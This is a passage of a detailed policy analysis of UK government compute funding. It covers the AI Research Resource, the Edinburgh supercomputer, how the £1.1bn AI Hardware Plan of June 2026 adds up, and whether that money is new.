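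The government was further from meeting the panel's request for an exascale computer by 2026. DSIT now promised Edinburgh a machine fast enough to have ranked among the world's top five in mid-2025, but did not commit to exascale performance.

In *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the trade body techUK praised the 2023 review for considering the needs of businesses and researchers as a whole, and for stressing the shortage of publicly owned compute. Clifford's plan had left simulation aside. The roadmap was closer to the review's approach because it brought simulation and AI back into one document.

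DSIT also wanted British researchers to make more use of machines abroad. By July 2025 Britain belonged to EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, and DSIT promised to make the most of the membership. But British ministers cannot reserve the shared European computers for national priorities, and being able to do that was Clifford's main reason for wanting public compute.

### How the government marked its first year

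On 29 January 2026 the government said in DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) that it had met its commitments on 38 of Clifford's 50 recommendations. This was the government's own assessment. The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* reported that the prime minister's data science team had built the online dashboard that displayed the scores.

The choice of what to measure also helped, because DSIT counted the commitments the government had made in response to Clifford, and these were sometimes easier to keep than what he had asked for. On his first recommendation, for example, ministers could fulfil much of their promise by publishing a roadmap, whereas Clifford had wanted the roadmap backed by ten years of funding. techUK's *Delivery must now be the focus of the UK's AI Opportunities Action* (2026) picked out "compute planning" as an area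 of notable progress. It added that people would increasingly judge the programme by how widely Britain used AI, and less by the number of actions completed on paper.

DSIT said the government was "already making good" on the twentyfold target, which was not due until 2030, and gave three pieces of evidence. It did not claim to have met the target.

The first was the launch of Isambard-AI in July 2025. This was an achievement, but it cannot count towards the expansion because DSIT had already included Isambard-AI in the 2025 starting point. The previous Conservative government had funded the machine.

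DSIT next cited up to £250m that it had "earmarked" for cloud computing, meaning that the money had a purpose but no supplier yet. The figure matches the AIRR's entire budget for the roadmap's first phase, a budget that was supposed to pay for AI infrastructure in general. If it is the same money, cloud companies could receive all of it.

The last item was a plan to make Dawn, the Cambridge supercomputer, six times more powerful by spring 2026. Dawn was a very small part of the AIRR, so the upgrade would probably add much less than the doubling that ministers had promised in January 2025. In its account of compute, DSIT did not mention the larger facility meant to provide that doubling, although it had intended to choose the site and suppliers by the end of 2025.

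Starmer's foreword made the spending on the twentyfold target look larger than it was. He wrote that the government had "committed £2 billion to expand UK compute capacity twentyfold by 2030". Only the AIRR was due to grow twentyfold, and its share was about £1bn. Most of the rest was for Edinburgh. In a press release three days earlier, DSIT (2026) had changed the roadmap's "up to £2 billion" to "over £2 billion", though the sums for the AIRR and Edinburgh were the same. By April, Narayan was using "up to" again in Parliament.

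Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle as science secretary, said at an event the day before the update that "we shouldn't try to outrun the US or China" in building the most or the biggest data centres, according to The Stack. A year earlier, Kyle had given the risk of falling behind those two countries as a reason for having a plan.

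## What the June 2026 plan commits

When Kendall launched the AI Hardware Plan at London Tech Week in June 2026, she chose a narrower area in which to compete with other countries. She said Britain already led the world in chip design and called this "a race Britain can win", according to *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the UK government's press release for the launch. The plan is mainly an industrial policy for companies that design AI hardware, and the new supercomputer is partly meant to give them a customer.

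The *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) sets out the UK government's aims to build hardware companies in Britain that can compete abroad, get British technology into as many AI systems as possible, and make Britain one of the best places in the world to develop AI hardware. Britain would concentrate on fields where it was already strong, such as chip design and photonics (the use of light to carry or process data), and keep buying from established foreign suppliers.

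A few large companies dominate the market for AI chips, but ministers thought it was opening up to competitors because developers increasingly want chips designed for one kind of work, especially inference. British start-ups design such chips but often struggle to get from a prototype to a first sale. The plan's four "pillars" (innovation, skills, procurement and investment) are meant to help them do so.

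The UK government was more ambitious about sales in the press release, where it expected the world market for AI chips to reach $1tn in the early 2030s and said that a 5 per cent share would bring Britain $50bn (about £37bn). The release also cited a new study of the whole British semiconductor industry, commissioned by DSIT, which put revenue at £10.6bn in 2024-25 and forecast about £14bn in 2030, or £17bn with high growth. The 5 per cent share was only an illustration, but £37bn is more than twice the study's highest forecast for the whole industry.

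Others defended the plan on grounds of national control. *UK Sovereign AI*, a guest article on the website of the University of Bristol's supercomputing centre, describes British firms losing an AI model overnight because of a decision in another country, and calls this "the entire case for sovereign AI". But the plan pays for chips and computers, which would not stop a foreign company from withdrawing its model. At most, public machines could help the company's customers train or run a substitute.

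### How the sums reach £1.1bn

The government gave the total as "over £1.1 billion" without showing the addition. Five items in the plan have a figure of their own and are not part of a larger item:

| Pillar | Commitment | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | New AIRR machine | £750m |
| Innovation | Design and testing of AI hardware | £120m |
| Innovation | Research on hardware security | £18m |
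| Skills | Bursaries, doctorates and outreach | £80m |
| Investment | British Business Bank money for a venture fund | up to £150m |
| Total | | up to £1,118m |

Ministers probably counted the same way, because the obvious alternatives fit the headline of "over" £1.1bn less well. Without the £18m, the total would be exactly £1.1bn. Counting only the £45m of new skills money, rather than the full £80m, would give £1,083m. The headline therefore seems to include £35m that the government had already promised for skills.

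The UK government described the total in the plan as "public and private investment", although all five sums come from the government or from public bodies, including the state-owned British Business Bank. The private money would presumably come from other investors in the venture fund, but ministers gave no figure for it.

Two-thirds of the total is for one computer. Most of the rest is money for grants and training that the government will not get back. The bank's £150m, however, is an investment that could make a profit or a loss, and it was still subject to due diligence and legal negotiations when ministers announced it.

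The plan mentions other public money that is not in its £1.1bn total. The £500m Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies, will back some hardware firms, and a "multi-billion pound" programme to buy cloud computing for the public sector will give them a chance to make sales. The government did not say how much of either would go on British hardware. The Next Web's *The UK just committed £1.3 billion to AI hardware, worker training* reached its higher figure by adding a separate £200m package to encourage the use of AI. The £1.1bn also excludes private investment that two foreign companies promised that week. AMD (2026) said it would invest up to £2bn in Britain over five years, and Nebius (2026) said it would spend about £1.7bn on three new sites.

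### What the smaller sums buy

Most of the £120m for innovation will pay for early grants, prototypes and joint research, because designing a chip can take years and cost millions of pounds before anyone knows whether it works. At least £20m of the £120m will expand the Scaling Inference Lab, where companies build their chips into complete systems and run real AI work on them to show customers how they perform. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a state body that funds high-risk research, set up the lab and had already invested £50m in this area. Oriole Networks, a London start-up, has worked there with AMD on a system that uses light instead of electrical signals to move data between chips.

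The £18m in security funding is for work on problems such as memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or change memory it should not touch. British researchers developed CHERI, a way of designing processors to block such access in hardware.

The plan gives no figure for manufacturing. The UK government promised to build a network of factories to make British designs, but accepted that only a few places in the world can produce the most advanced chips. It proposed to use partnerships to secure access to foreign plants, so many British-designed chips will probably be made abroad.

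The skills funding is small relative to the shortage it addresses. The government estimated that the semiconductor industry would be 10,400 workers short by 2030 if it grew by 7 per cent a year. The largest item, at £48m, includes undergraduate bursaries in subjects such as electronic engineering, with the number rising from 300 in 2025-26 to 500 in 2027-28. Even if every bursary went to a different student, they would support 1,200 people over three years, and those who start in 2027 will mostly graduate in 2030 or later. Another £20m will support 500 doctoral students, and £12m will pay for a new doctoral training centre in chip design.

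Playground Global, an American venture capital firm, will run the new investment fund and open its first office outside the United States. The British Business Bank's £150m is the largest investment it has ever made in a fund, but chip companies need a lot of capital. Fractile, a British designer of inference chips, raised £165m in a single round in May 2026. The government hopes its share will attract private investors, and without them the fund could not support many companies of Fractile's size.

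### Sums inside other sums

Starmer opened London Tech Week by promising to buy "specialist AI chips worth around £400m", Computer Weekly reported in *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment*. The £400m is part of the £750m for the AIRR supercomputer. Sandle, Tabahriti and Young (2026) wrote in *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* that the plan "builds on" the £400m. This could suggest that the £400m is additional, but their list of figures correctly includes the chips in the supercomputer's budget.

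The government would first spend £150m of the £400m on new inference chips through an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that is not yet on sale if it meets an agreed specification. It had previously promised £100m for this. It planned to award the contracts in the summer of 2026 but announced them only in December, when the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) named Fractile, OLIX and Lumai as the suppliers. The other £250m is for more specialised chips as the technology matures.

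The £150m for "novel chips" and the £150m for "inference chips" are the same money, because the plan describes a single purchase of "novel, high-performance inference chips". Blackman, in *UK pumps money into sovereign AI*, could not tell from the press release whether they were the same. The British Business Bank's £150m is separate. The plan also contains two different sums of £20m, one for the Scaling Inference Lab and one for doctoral students. Mistakenly adding the £400m and the lab's £20m would raise the total from £1,118m to £1,538m.

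### Two supercomputers at £750m each

The supercomputer in the plan is separate from the one that ministers had promised Edinburgh a year earlier, but the two cost the same, and some reporters took them for one machine. Blackman wrote that the AIRR's mixed-chip computer would open at the University of Edinburgh by 2030 and that its tender was about to begin, but the tender was for Edinburgh's own machine, the successor to ARCHER2. The UK government mentioned both computers in its press release but described the Edinburgh tender as "in addition to" the £1.1bn plan.

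| | New AIRR machine | Edinburgh machine |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the £1.1bn plan | yes | no |
| £750m announced | June 2026 | June 2025 |
| Main purpose | AI, especially inference | high-precision simulation |
| Site in June 2026 | not chosen | University of Edinburgh |
| What the £750m covers | building the machine | building and operating it |

The UK government had already set separate budgets for the two in its 2025 roadmap, and UKRI described the Edinburgh money as its own to invest.

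The AIRR machine will probably cost more over its lifetime than Edinburgh's, because its £750m is for construction alone, while Edinburgh's £750m must also cover running costs.

### The new AIRR machine

Isambard-AI runs on thousands of copies of one Nvidia chip. The new AIRR machine will be "heterogeneous", combining several kinds of chip. Established processors will provide general computing power for AI, and groups of specialised chips will run trained models. Some work will need both. An AI agent, for example, may query a large model hundreds of times during one task and run ordinary programs in between.

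The machine will therefore need software that sends each part of a job to a suitable chip. Callosum, a London start-up in this young field, received the Sovereign AI Fund's first investment, and the UK government said its approach could make systems like the new machine possible. Installation could be slow, as it was with ARCHER2, and the AIRR machine will add chips from companies that have never supplied a national supercomputer.

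Ministers also want to connect quantum computers to the machine, but they promised only that it would have the "potential" for this. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to attempt certain calculations that ordinary machines cannot do in a reasonable time.

In its press release, the UK government said the computer would be "one of the most advanced in the world when deployed in 2030", but it gave no measure for checking this. The Top500 ranking would be a poor guide to a machine built largely for inference.

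The government also promised to double the AIRR time available to companies backed by the Sovereign AI Fund. This changes how AIRR time is shared, so other users will have less unless total capacity grows enough to compensate.

In June ministers did not say how much computing power the new machine would have, where it would go or what it would cost to run. Some answers came in July in DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice asking institutions whether they could host it. The notice divides the budget as follows:

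£150m (first inference chips) + £250m (further specialised chips) + £350m (established hardware, data centre and related infrastructure) = £750m.

The £350m must also cover buildings and electrical equipment, so well under half the budget will go on proven types of processor. DSIT expects to open the first part of the machine in early 2028, using up to 10 megawatts of electricity. It expects to open the rest in the financial year 2029-30, when the whole system will need 20 to 30 megawatts. That year ends in March, so the full machine must open between January and March 2030 to meet both this timetable and the June promise of 2030.

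DSIT had still not chosen a site. It limited eligibility to British research organisations, or partnerships led by one, that had already run large computers for users across the country. Edinburgh meets those conditions, so it could host both £750m machines. DSIT expected its secretary of state to make the final decision, but Burnham abolished the department that month, so the choice has presumably passed to the business secretary.

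According to the notice, running costs and a quantum module "may" receive extra money. DSIT gave no estimate for either. At an assumed price of 20p per kilowatt-hour, electricity alone would cost about £35m to £53m a year for a machine drawing 20 to 30 megawatts continuously, or roughly £175m to £265m over five years.

The notice gives no capacity in AI exaflops either, although this is the largest single purchase the government has announced towards its target of 420. A practical reason is that DSIT could not know how fast the machine would be before choosing the chips, but ministers had already fixed the price, as they did at Edinburgh in 2025.

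## Three readings of the plan: continuation, revision, reversal

In her foreword to the UK government's AI Hardware Plan of 8 June 2026, Liz Kendall called the plan "an evolution" in the way the state supports the semiconductor industry, but her department's press release that day was headlined "A decisive shift to power British AI".

Both phrases are about chip companies and leave open how the plan relates to earlier promises of public compute. The plan may continue the 2025 programme, revise its purpose, or reverse the 2024 cancellations. Ministers have argued that it is a continuation and that it is a revision, sometimes in the same document. Nobody appears to have publicly called it a reversal, so that reading is an inference from what critics said in 2024 and 2025.

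### Continuation: carrying out the promises of 2025

Ministers wrote that the plan "builds on the AI Opportunities Action Plan", which Matt Clifford wrote for them in January 2025, and credited that earlier plan with the aim of making Britain "an AI maker, not an AI taker". They cited the "over £1 billion" that the Compute Roadmap had promised the AIRR, and argued that this spending and private data centres were creating demand for hardware that British companies could help to meet. On this account, the government set out in the roadmap how much computing power it would buy, and is now using the Hardware Plan to decide some of what goes inside the machines.

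The main promises of 2025 also still stand. In March 2026 Narayan again told Parliament that the AIRR would grow twentyfold and that Edinburgh would get a new supercomputer, and ministers do not seem to have withdrawn either promise since. Cambridge launched Zenith, a £36m upgrade to Dawn, in the same week as the plan, and EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) reported on 25 June that construction had begun in Edinburgh.

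The plan then survived a change of prime minister. The UK government's website now labels it a publication of "the 2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government", but Andy Burnham's ministers have continued to fund it. In December the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced contracts worth £146.8m with three British chip companies, close to the £150m that Kendall had promised. Burnham and Starmer belong to the same party, which made the plan easier to keep than the Edinburgh project, which did not survive the change of government in 2024. Some of the trade press had seen continuity from the start. ITPro's *UK's AI Hardware Plan welcomed by industry* described the government in June as "continuing its push" on AI infrastructure.

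The continuity reading depends first on where the £750m comes from. Ministers who argue for continuity have to explain the word "new" in their press release, which promised a "New £750 million for a national AI supercomputer". If the machine carries out the roadmap, its funding should come from the roughly £1bn the roadmap had already set aside for the AIRR. If the money is additional, ministers have gone beyond the roadmap and still need to say how they will spend the original sum.

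Which reading is right also depends on how much computing power the money buys. Ministers left the twentyfold target out of the June press release. They could keep the AIRR, its budget and the 2030 date and still break the 2025 promise, which was about capacity.

### Revision: compute as a tool of chip policy and national control

Kendall argued for a change of purpose at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, on 28 April 2026, six weeks before the plan. She said that countries pull ahead when they master "the defining currency of their age", which had once been navies, railways and power grids and was now AI (Kendall 2026, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*). She said five companies controlled 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier, and concluded that Britain "must have greater control".

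Kendall used "control" to mean that Britain would reduce its dependence on others in a few areas of national importance and try to become "an indispensable partner". She contrasted this with countries that wanted to build everything themselves, from the energy supply to the finished application. The reasoning behind Britain's approach is that a country that makes a part others need has bargaining power, even if it buys most of its technology abroad. To achieve this, Kendall wanted more support for British AI companies and closer work with other "middle power" nations. She announced the Hardware Plan as part of the support for British companies.

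In the speech, Kendall mentioned public supercomputers only as a benefit for companies. Firms backed by the Sovereign AI Fund would get free computing time on the largest machines, and she said that several were already on board, with thirty more in the pipeline. She did not mention the Edinburgh project or the target for the AIRR. PoliticsHome wrote that the speech signalled "a step change" in British policy.

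Ministers kept to this emphasis in June. In *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*, Starmer (2026) announced "a new strategy" to develop "sovereign compute capability". He promised to buy about £400m of specialist chips but did not mention the supercomputer they would go into. The next day, in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*, Kendall presented the machine as part of the government's procurement plan, with the state as a "first customer" for start-ups. She compared her approach to Britain's Olympic funding, which gives the most money to the sports with the best chance of medals.

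Kendall also took her historical precedent from industrial policy. In the 1970s James Callaghan's government invested £50m in Inmos, a Bristol semiconductor start-up, and some former Inmos staff later helped to build Arm, now Britain's most valuable company. "Labour governments have done this before and we will do it again," Kendall said. Inmos was a chip business, whereas ministers had presented the AIRR chiefly as a service to researchers who could not get enough computing time. The new machine would still serve researchers, but ministers said in the Hardware Plan that it would run "real research workloads" partly to show how well the suppliers' chips performed.

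The government's stated reasons changed again under Burnham. Kendall had spoken of jobs, but the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, put them first when he announced the chip contracts in December. He presented the contracts as part of a "mission to reindustrialise Britain" that would create more than 450 jobs.

The chip industry liked the plan, at least in the comments the government chose to publish. All four of the executives quoted in the June press release had an interest in it:

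- Pat Gelsinger is a partner at Playground Global, which will run the plan's venture fund.
- James Regan heads Oriole Networks, which uses the state-funded Scaling Inference Lab.
- Andy McLean heads the UK Semiconductor Centre, which is helping to design the new innovation programme.
- Richard Grisenthwaite is chief architect at Arm, the government's partner in the skills programme.

Their praise is good evidence that the plan suits chip companies. The government did not quote any scientist who uses the AIRR.

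Andy Hazell, who works for the centre that runs Isambard-AI, made the most concrete argument for national control in a guest article for the University of Bristol. "If you rent your AI from abroad, someone else holds the off switch," he wrote. His example was the American company Anthropic, which switched off its two most powerful AI models worldwide on the Friday after the plan appeared. The US government had banned foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic withdrew them from all customers rather than block only some.

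Hazell wanted Britain to have enough "leverage points", including specialised chips, supercomputers, data, open models and skilled people, though he did not think it could own every part of the technology. His example of a British substitute for the withdrawn models was Lumen Sovereign, a coding model that the British company Cosine was training with support from the Sovereign AI programme.

Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting drew a similar distinction in SC Media UK. He thought a business could have "operational sovereignty" by keeping its systems in Britain and designing them so that it could change model suppliers, but would still lack "strategic sovereignty" while foreign companies controlled the best models. The plan does little to change that, and officials may not want it to. Hazell reports that Oliver Ilott, a senior DSIT official, told a panel that week that he wanted Britain to be the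 easiest country in which to deploy overseas models.

The plan is also small for a policy of national control. *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026) reported that by September technology executives were asking the government for more than £20bn for sovereign AI infrastructure, about 18 times the value of the plan. Technology companies could expect to receive some of that money, so their figure is a poor guide to what Britain needs. Kendall would presumably answer that leverage costs less than independence, because Britain has to be good at only a few things that other countries want. That is reasonable in principle, but the British chips going into the AIRR have yet to win such a position in the market.

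A bigger difficulty for this reading is that Kendall did not invent the policy of helping British chip companies. In a July 2025 written statement to Parliament, ministers said they would use the AIRR and the AI Growth Zones "to support domestic suppliers across the AI hardware stack". Clifford had recommended something similar in January 2025, and the government had promised £100m for new inference chips before it published the Hardware Plan.

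She did make the purchase much larger, raising it from £100m to £400m. The government called the £400m for specialised chips "a significant increase on previous plans", and it is more than half the budget of the new machine. A £100m purchase could have been a side project for the AIRR, but one this large will shape what the machine can do. Whether this amounts to a new purpose depends on how officials choose the chips and who gets to use them. If they buy the hardware that best suits researchers, and some of it happens to be British, the purpose has changed little. It has changed a good deal if they accept worse hardware to give British companies a sale, or if companies take machine time that researchers would otherwise have had.

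### Reversal: paying later for what Labour cancelled

The case for seeing the plan as a reversal starts with two articles by Peter Coveney, who directs a computational science centre at University College London, and Roger Highfield, science director of the Science Museum. The first, *The UK's lack of long-term vision on supercomputing does not compute*, followed the March 2023 Budget, when the exascale computer was newly promised. They asked ministers not to let it become "another fix-and-forget policy" and thought it was already time to plan for a zettascale machine, a thousand times faster.

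In August 2024, a week after the cancellation, Coveney and Highfield called British policy a "stop-go shambles". The United States, China, Japan and several other countries had spent more than a decade preparing for exascale computing. In Britain, Conservative ministers had announced a machine without making clear where all the money would come from, and Labour had dropped it. Coveney and Highfield blamed both governments, and called the Conservatives' plans "a hallucination".

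They also objected to ministers separating AI from the rest of science. GPUs are good at simulation too, and some scientists can already run weather or blood-flow models on more than 40,000 of them. But they wrote that the previous government had given simulation researchers little access to Isambard-AI, which they compared to letting only AI researchers use the James Webb Space Telescope. They did not think cloud computing could replace a large public machine, because they considered it too weak for the hardest problems, expensive to rent from American companies and a risk to confidential national data. Coveney's own field, simulating the human body, needs very large computers, so he had a direct interest in the outcome, though that does not make the argument wrong.

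They wanted a national plan lasting decades and covering hardware, software and people, with AI and simulation together. Parsons, whose centre would have run the exascale machine, also complained about the delay. In 2025 he showed a timeline that began in 2017 and ended with "Project stalled", and called it "far too long". In its response to the Compute Roadmap that July, techUK welcomed the government's plans beyond 2030 but said "inconsistent compute policy" over the previous year had worsened the shortage of capacity.

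The Conservatives blamed Labour alone. In August 2024, The Herald reported Andrew Griffith as saying that either Labour had "lower ambitions" for British technology or the new science secretary could not win the chancellor's support. In *London needs the Conservatives to restore its tech crown*, Alan Mak called the cancellation "a strategic misstep" and warned that Britain could become "an innovation backwater". In May 2025, according to Hansard, he asked whether the government would reinstate the machine. He also predicted on his website that the chancellor would cut the science department's budget in real terms the next month. Instead, she increased its capital budget slightly in real terms and restored funding for Edinburgh.

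By 2026 at least one prominent Conservative critic had turned from the cancelled computer to technological sovereignty. In a debate on 10 March, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty Debate* (2026), Julia Lopez, a former digital infrastructure minister, complained that Labour had no sovereignty strategy and was making Britain more dependent on American cloud companies. She did not mention the computer. Like Kendall, she rejected self-sufficiency. She wanted Britain to become "an indispensable part of any critical supply chain", as Taiwan and the Netherlands had done in chips. Kendall told her RUSI audience much the same seven weeks later, so Lopez's criticism fits the revision reading better than the reversal one.

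Applied to June 2026, the stop-go argument would be that Labour will spend more than it saved, and researchers will have waited several years for the machines. Labour cancelled £500m of spending on the AIRR that Jeremy Hunt had planned to complete by March 2026, and now intends to spend £750m on an AIRR machine that will not be complete until 2030. It also cancelled an £800m computer in Edinburgh and is now building one there for up to £750m.

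The dates weaken this argument about the Hardware Plan. Labour changed its mind about Edinburgh in June 2025, a year before the plan, and the plan does not include the Edinburgh money. The Stack and Holyrood, a Scottish politics magazine, both called that decision a U-turn. The AIRR is a better example because the plan pays for a large expansion of it, but the government had already promised in January 2025 to expand it.

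Labour can also deny that it cancelled anything real. *Funding for Edinburgh's supercomputer 'never existed', says technology secretary* (Villegas, 2025) reports Peter Kyle's version of that defence. Delay may have saved some money, since Clifford expected AI chips to become much better value by 2030, but that doesn't help scientists who needed them in 2026.

The right reading for Edinburgh depends on whether the new computer can do the work that scientists wanted from the exascale machine. If it can, Labour has reversed its decision and the main loss is time. Otherwise, Labour has restored most of the budget but not the original project.

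### Which readings can hold together

The continuation and reversal readings are easy to reconcile because they start from different dates. A government can cancel a programme in 2024, restore much of it in 2025 and continue it in 2026. Ministers would contradict this record only if they claimed an unbroken policy since 2023, which Labour has no wish to do because it blamed the Conservatives for the original promises.

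The plan can also be read as both a revision and a reversal, though people disagree about what that means. Hazell thought the June 2026 announcements looked for the first time like "a long-term plan rather than a string of one-off bets". Coveney and Highfield had accused ministers of chasing "shiny new things" for headlines, and someone who shared their view could see the new interest in British chips as another change of direction. A supercomputer designed partly to help start-ups could lose support if a later government cared less about the chip industry.

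Continuation and revision are harder to reconcile. Both can be true if British chips are fast, cheap and ready in time, because the government would then reach its capacity target and help its chip companies with the same money. If the chips are late or disappointing, ministers will have to either buy more hardware from established suppliers such as Nvidia to try to meet the 2030 target, or wait for the British companies and miss it.

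## Is the £1.1bn new money, and how firmly is it committed?

Ministers may have to buy extra hardware to reach the 2030 target. How much money they have left for it depends on whether the £750m for the new AIRR machine was added to the "over £1 billion" promised to the AIRR in 2025 or came out of it.

When politicians call money "new", they may mean that it has not been announced before, that it increases a programme's budget, or that the Treasury has raised the total the department can spend. Jeremy Hunt's £900m of March 2023 had not been announced before, but it apparently did not raise the department's total.

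### The smaller sums

The UK government was most exact about skills funding, saying in its June press release that £45m of the £80m was new. The two doctoral schemes account for £32m of that. The remaining £13m must be the increase in the existing semiconductor skills programme's budget, from £35m to £48m.

Ministers presented the £120m for innovation and the £18m for hardware security as new programmes, and gave no earlier budget for either. It is less clear whether the department received extra money for them. UKRI is helping to design the innovation programme, and by December 2025 it had already divided up its own budget, including £7.4bn to help innovative companies grow, according to the National Audit Office. Some of the £120m could come from that budget.

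The British Business Bank's £150m is new for hardware companies. But it is an investment, not a grant, so ministers may have been able to promise it without raising any department's budget.

The advance market commitment for inference chips grew from the £100m Liz Kendall offered in November 2025 to £150m. This adds nothing to the £1.1bn, because the chips are part of the £750m machine. The extra £50m for untried chips will come from the rest of the machine's budget.

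### The £750m machine

The planned £750m supercomputer accounts for about two-thirds of the £1.1bn, so whether the total is new money depends mostly on how the machine is funded. Ministers described the £750m in two ways on the same day. The press release's wording suggests new money, but in the plan the UK government promised "a new £750m heterogeneous AI supercomputer", which could mean a new machine paid for with existing money.

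The Compute Roadmap of July 2025 provides the best evidence that the money is old. The new machine costs about as much as DSIT had planned to spend on the AIRR in the roadmap's entire second phase, which starts in 2027. The timing fits too, because the first part of the machine is due to open in early 2028.

Ministers also treated the AIRR's budget as existing money in the plan. They listed the roadmap's "over £1 billion" among Britain's strengths, as an investment the government was already making, and called for a more joined-up approach to "maximise both the economic impact of these compute investments" and Britain's control over AI hardware. This reads like a plan for spending the £1bn well, and its only large purchase for the AIRR is the supercomputer.

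The AIRR's other known purchases would use up the rest. In January 2026 the government set aside up to £250m for renting cloud computing, which brings the total to £1bn. The month before, a procurement notice had given a more precise figure for the cloud contract. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025) put its total value at £214.4m. If the £36m for Zenith, the Cambridge upgrade, came from the same budget, the sum is:

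£750m (new machine) + £214.4m (cloud contract) + £36m (Zenith) = £1,000.4m.

The fit is so close that it may be partly luck. With the full £250m for cloud computing, the three purchases would total £1,036m, which would also match "over £1 billion".

There is also no sign that the total for public compute has risen. Early in 2026 both DSIT and Narayan still put it at about £2bn. An extra £750m would have taken it to about £2.75bn and the AIRR's share to about £1.75bn. In June ministers pointed out that the chip commitment had grown by £50m and that £45m of the skills money was new, so they would very probably have mentioned a rise of more than a third in the whole compute programme.

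The main evidence on the other side is the press release's "New £750 million". Part of the sum could also be new, if DSIT had meant to spend some of the second phase on other things and then received more money to replace it. That the £750m comes from the 2025 budget is therefore an inference, but a strong one. On that basis the plan divides as follows:

| Item | Sum | Promised earlier | New in June 2026 |
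|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR machine | £750m | probably £750m | probably none |
| Innovation and testing | £120m | none stated | £120m |
| Hardware security | £18m | none stated | £18m |
| Skills | £80m | £35m | £45m |
| Venture fund | up to £150m | none stated | up to £150m |
| Total | up to £1,118m | about £785m | up to £333m |

About 30 per cent of the plan would then be new, and nearly half of that would be the bank's investment. If the inference is wrong and the machine's budget is new, the new money could be at most £983m, because ministers had already promised £100m of the chips and £35m of the skills funding.

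If the inference is right, almost all of the roadmap's money for the AIRR is accounted for. Little would remain for the supercomputer that ministers promised in January 2025, which was meant to double the AIRR's capacity, unless the new machine has replaced it. Ministers would also have to find money elsewhere for the new machine's running costs and possible quantum module.

An MP could settle whether the £750m is new money by asking a parliamentary question about the AIRR's total budget from 2025-26 to 2029-30. A total of about £1.75bn would mean it is new, and a little over £1bn would mean it isn't. The financial section of the machine's business case would be even more useful, because it should show how much the department expects to pay each year and from which budget. The Estimates, the spending plans Parliament votes on each year, would be less useful, because their headings are so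 broad that they may not list spending on a single computer separately.

Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026) reported in November that the Lords Science and Technology Committee had begun an inquiry into British computing infrastructure. The inquiry is a suitable occasion for Parliament to ask about the £1.1bn.

### A budget that ends in March 2030

If the £750m had already been allocated, it is more secure than a new promise would be. Government Technology's *Compute roadmap to boost AI* described the roadmap as a way to deliver £1bn that the Spending Review had already allocated. Kendall launched the Hardware Plan at a technology conference, not in a Budget. If she had been promising a further £750m without an increase from the Treasury, she would have had to take it from other research, the same problem that stopped the Edinburgh supercomputer in 2024.

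The Spending Review set capital budgets only up to March 2030, and the complete machine is due between January and March 2030. An 18-month delay like ARCHER2's would push some of the final payments into years for which the Treasury has not set a budget.

Delays of some kind are common. The National Audit Office looked at 24 projects under way in UKRI's Infrastructure Fund in December 2025, and only 14 reported that they expected to achieve their aims and faced no major threat. Fixing the price early, as DSIT did with the AIRR machine, does not guarantee that a project will be built as planned. UKRI raised its funding for new buildings at the John Innes Centre, a plant science institute, from £318m to £368m, and the centre still had to scale back what it would build.

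A change of government could also put the money at risk. Nearly a third of the AIRR's money was due in 2029, and Britain must hold a general election by August of that year, so the ministers who make the largest payments may belong to a different party from those who promised them. They would find a signed contract harder to abandon than a line in a budget, so it matters whether the government signs for the main hardware before the election.

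Nearly all the AIRR machine's running costs will come after March 2030. In her foreword, Kendall called the plan "a long-term commitment", but neither she nor the Treasury announced a budget for operating the machine. The National Audit Office found two DSIT programmes with budgets beyond March 2030. One is the National Quantum Computing Centre, for which the Treasury approved at least £287m over ten years in July 2025, showing that it can commit money for a decade when it thinks a technology important enough. The audit came out before the Hardware Plan, so the Treasury may since have agreed something similar for the AIRR machine, though ministers mentioned no such budget in June.

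By December 2026, the government had signed contracts worth £146.8m, about a fifth of the machine's cost, for new inference chips. This was the most firmly committed part of the plan, though also the most experimental. The government may not have to pay if the chips miss the agreed specification, and it cannot be sure of getting a working product.

Ministers claimed more than this. EconoTimes' *Britain Says AI Hardware Support Topped £300 Million Since June* (2026) reported the government's statement that it had delivered over £300m of support in six months, and noted that officials had not shown how they reached the figure. Besides the chip contracts, the article lists:

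- £35m in calls for research on energy-efficient hardware;
- up to £25m in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services for British chip designers;
- £25m for the Scaling Inference Lab, up from the "at least £20m" promised in June;
- the £18m hardware security programme;
- £9.8m for the AIRR Foundry, a new facility at Durham University;
- £3m for teaching about semiconductors in schools.

These come to about £263m. Counting the entire £48m skills programme instead of the £3m for schools would bring the total to about £308m, but £35m of that programme is older than the plan. Officials may have counted differently, since they also referred to private investment.

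"Delivered" is too strong a word. A research call is an invitation to apply for money, and the schools programme was not due to start until January 2027. The chip companies had contracts, but the machine that will use their chips did not yet exist. Amazon is offering credits for its own services, which is little evidence of how firmly the government has committed public money.

### What changed under Burnham

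The plan was six weeks old when Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished the department responsible for it. Peers asked an urgent question about the decision. Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that "we should not see science and technology as an isolated issue" and that spreading the work across departments would make government more coherent. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) described the new government as under pressure to clarify its funding and strategy for AI and science.

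By contrast, Ben Johnson, a former adviser to DSIT, predicted in City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’: Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department* that science and AI would lose out in a business department that also had to deal with steel and workers' rights. This is a reasonable worry about the AIRR, because its largest payments are still to come and will have to compete with those other demands.

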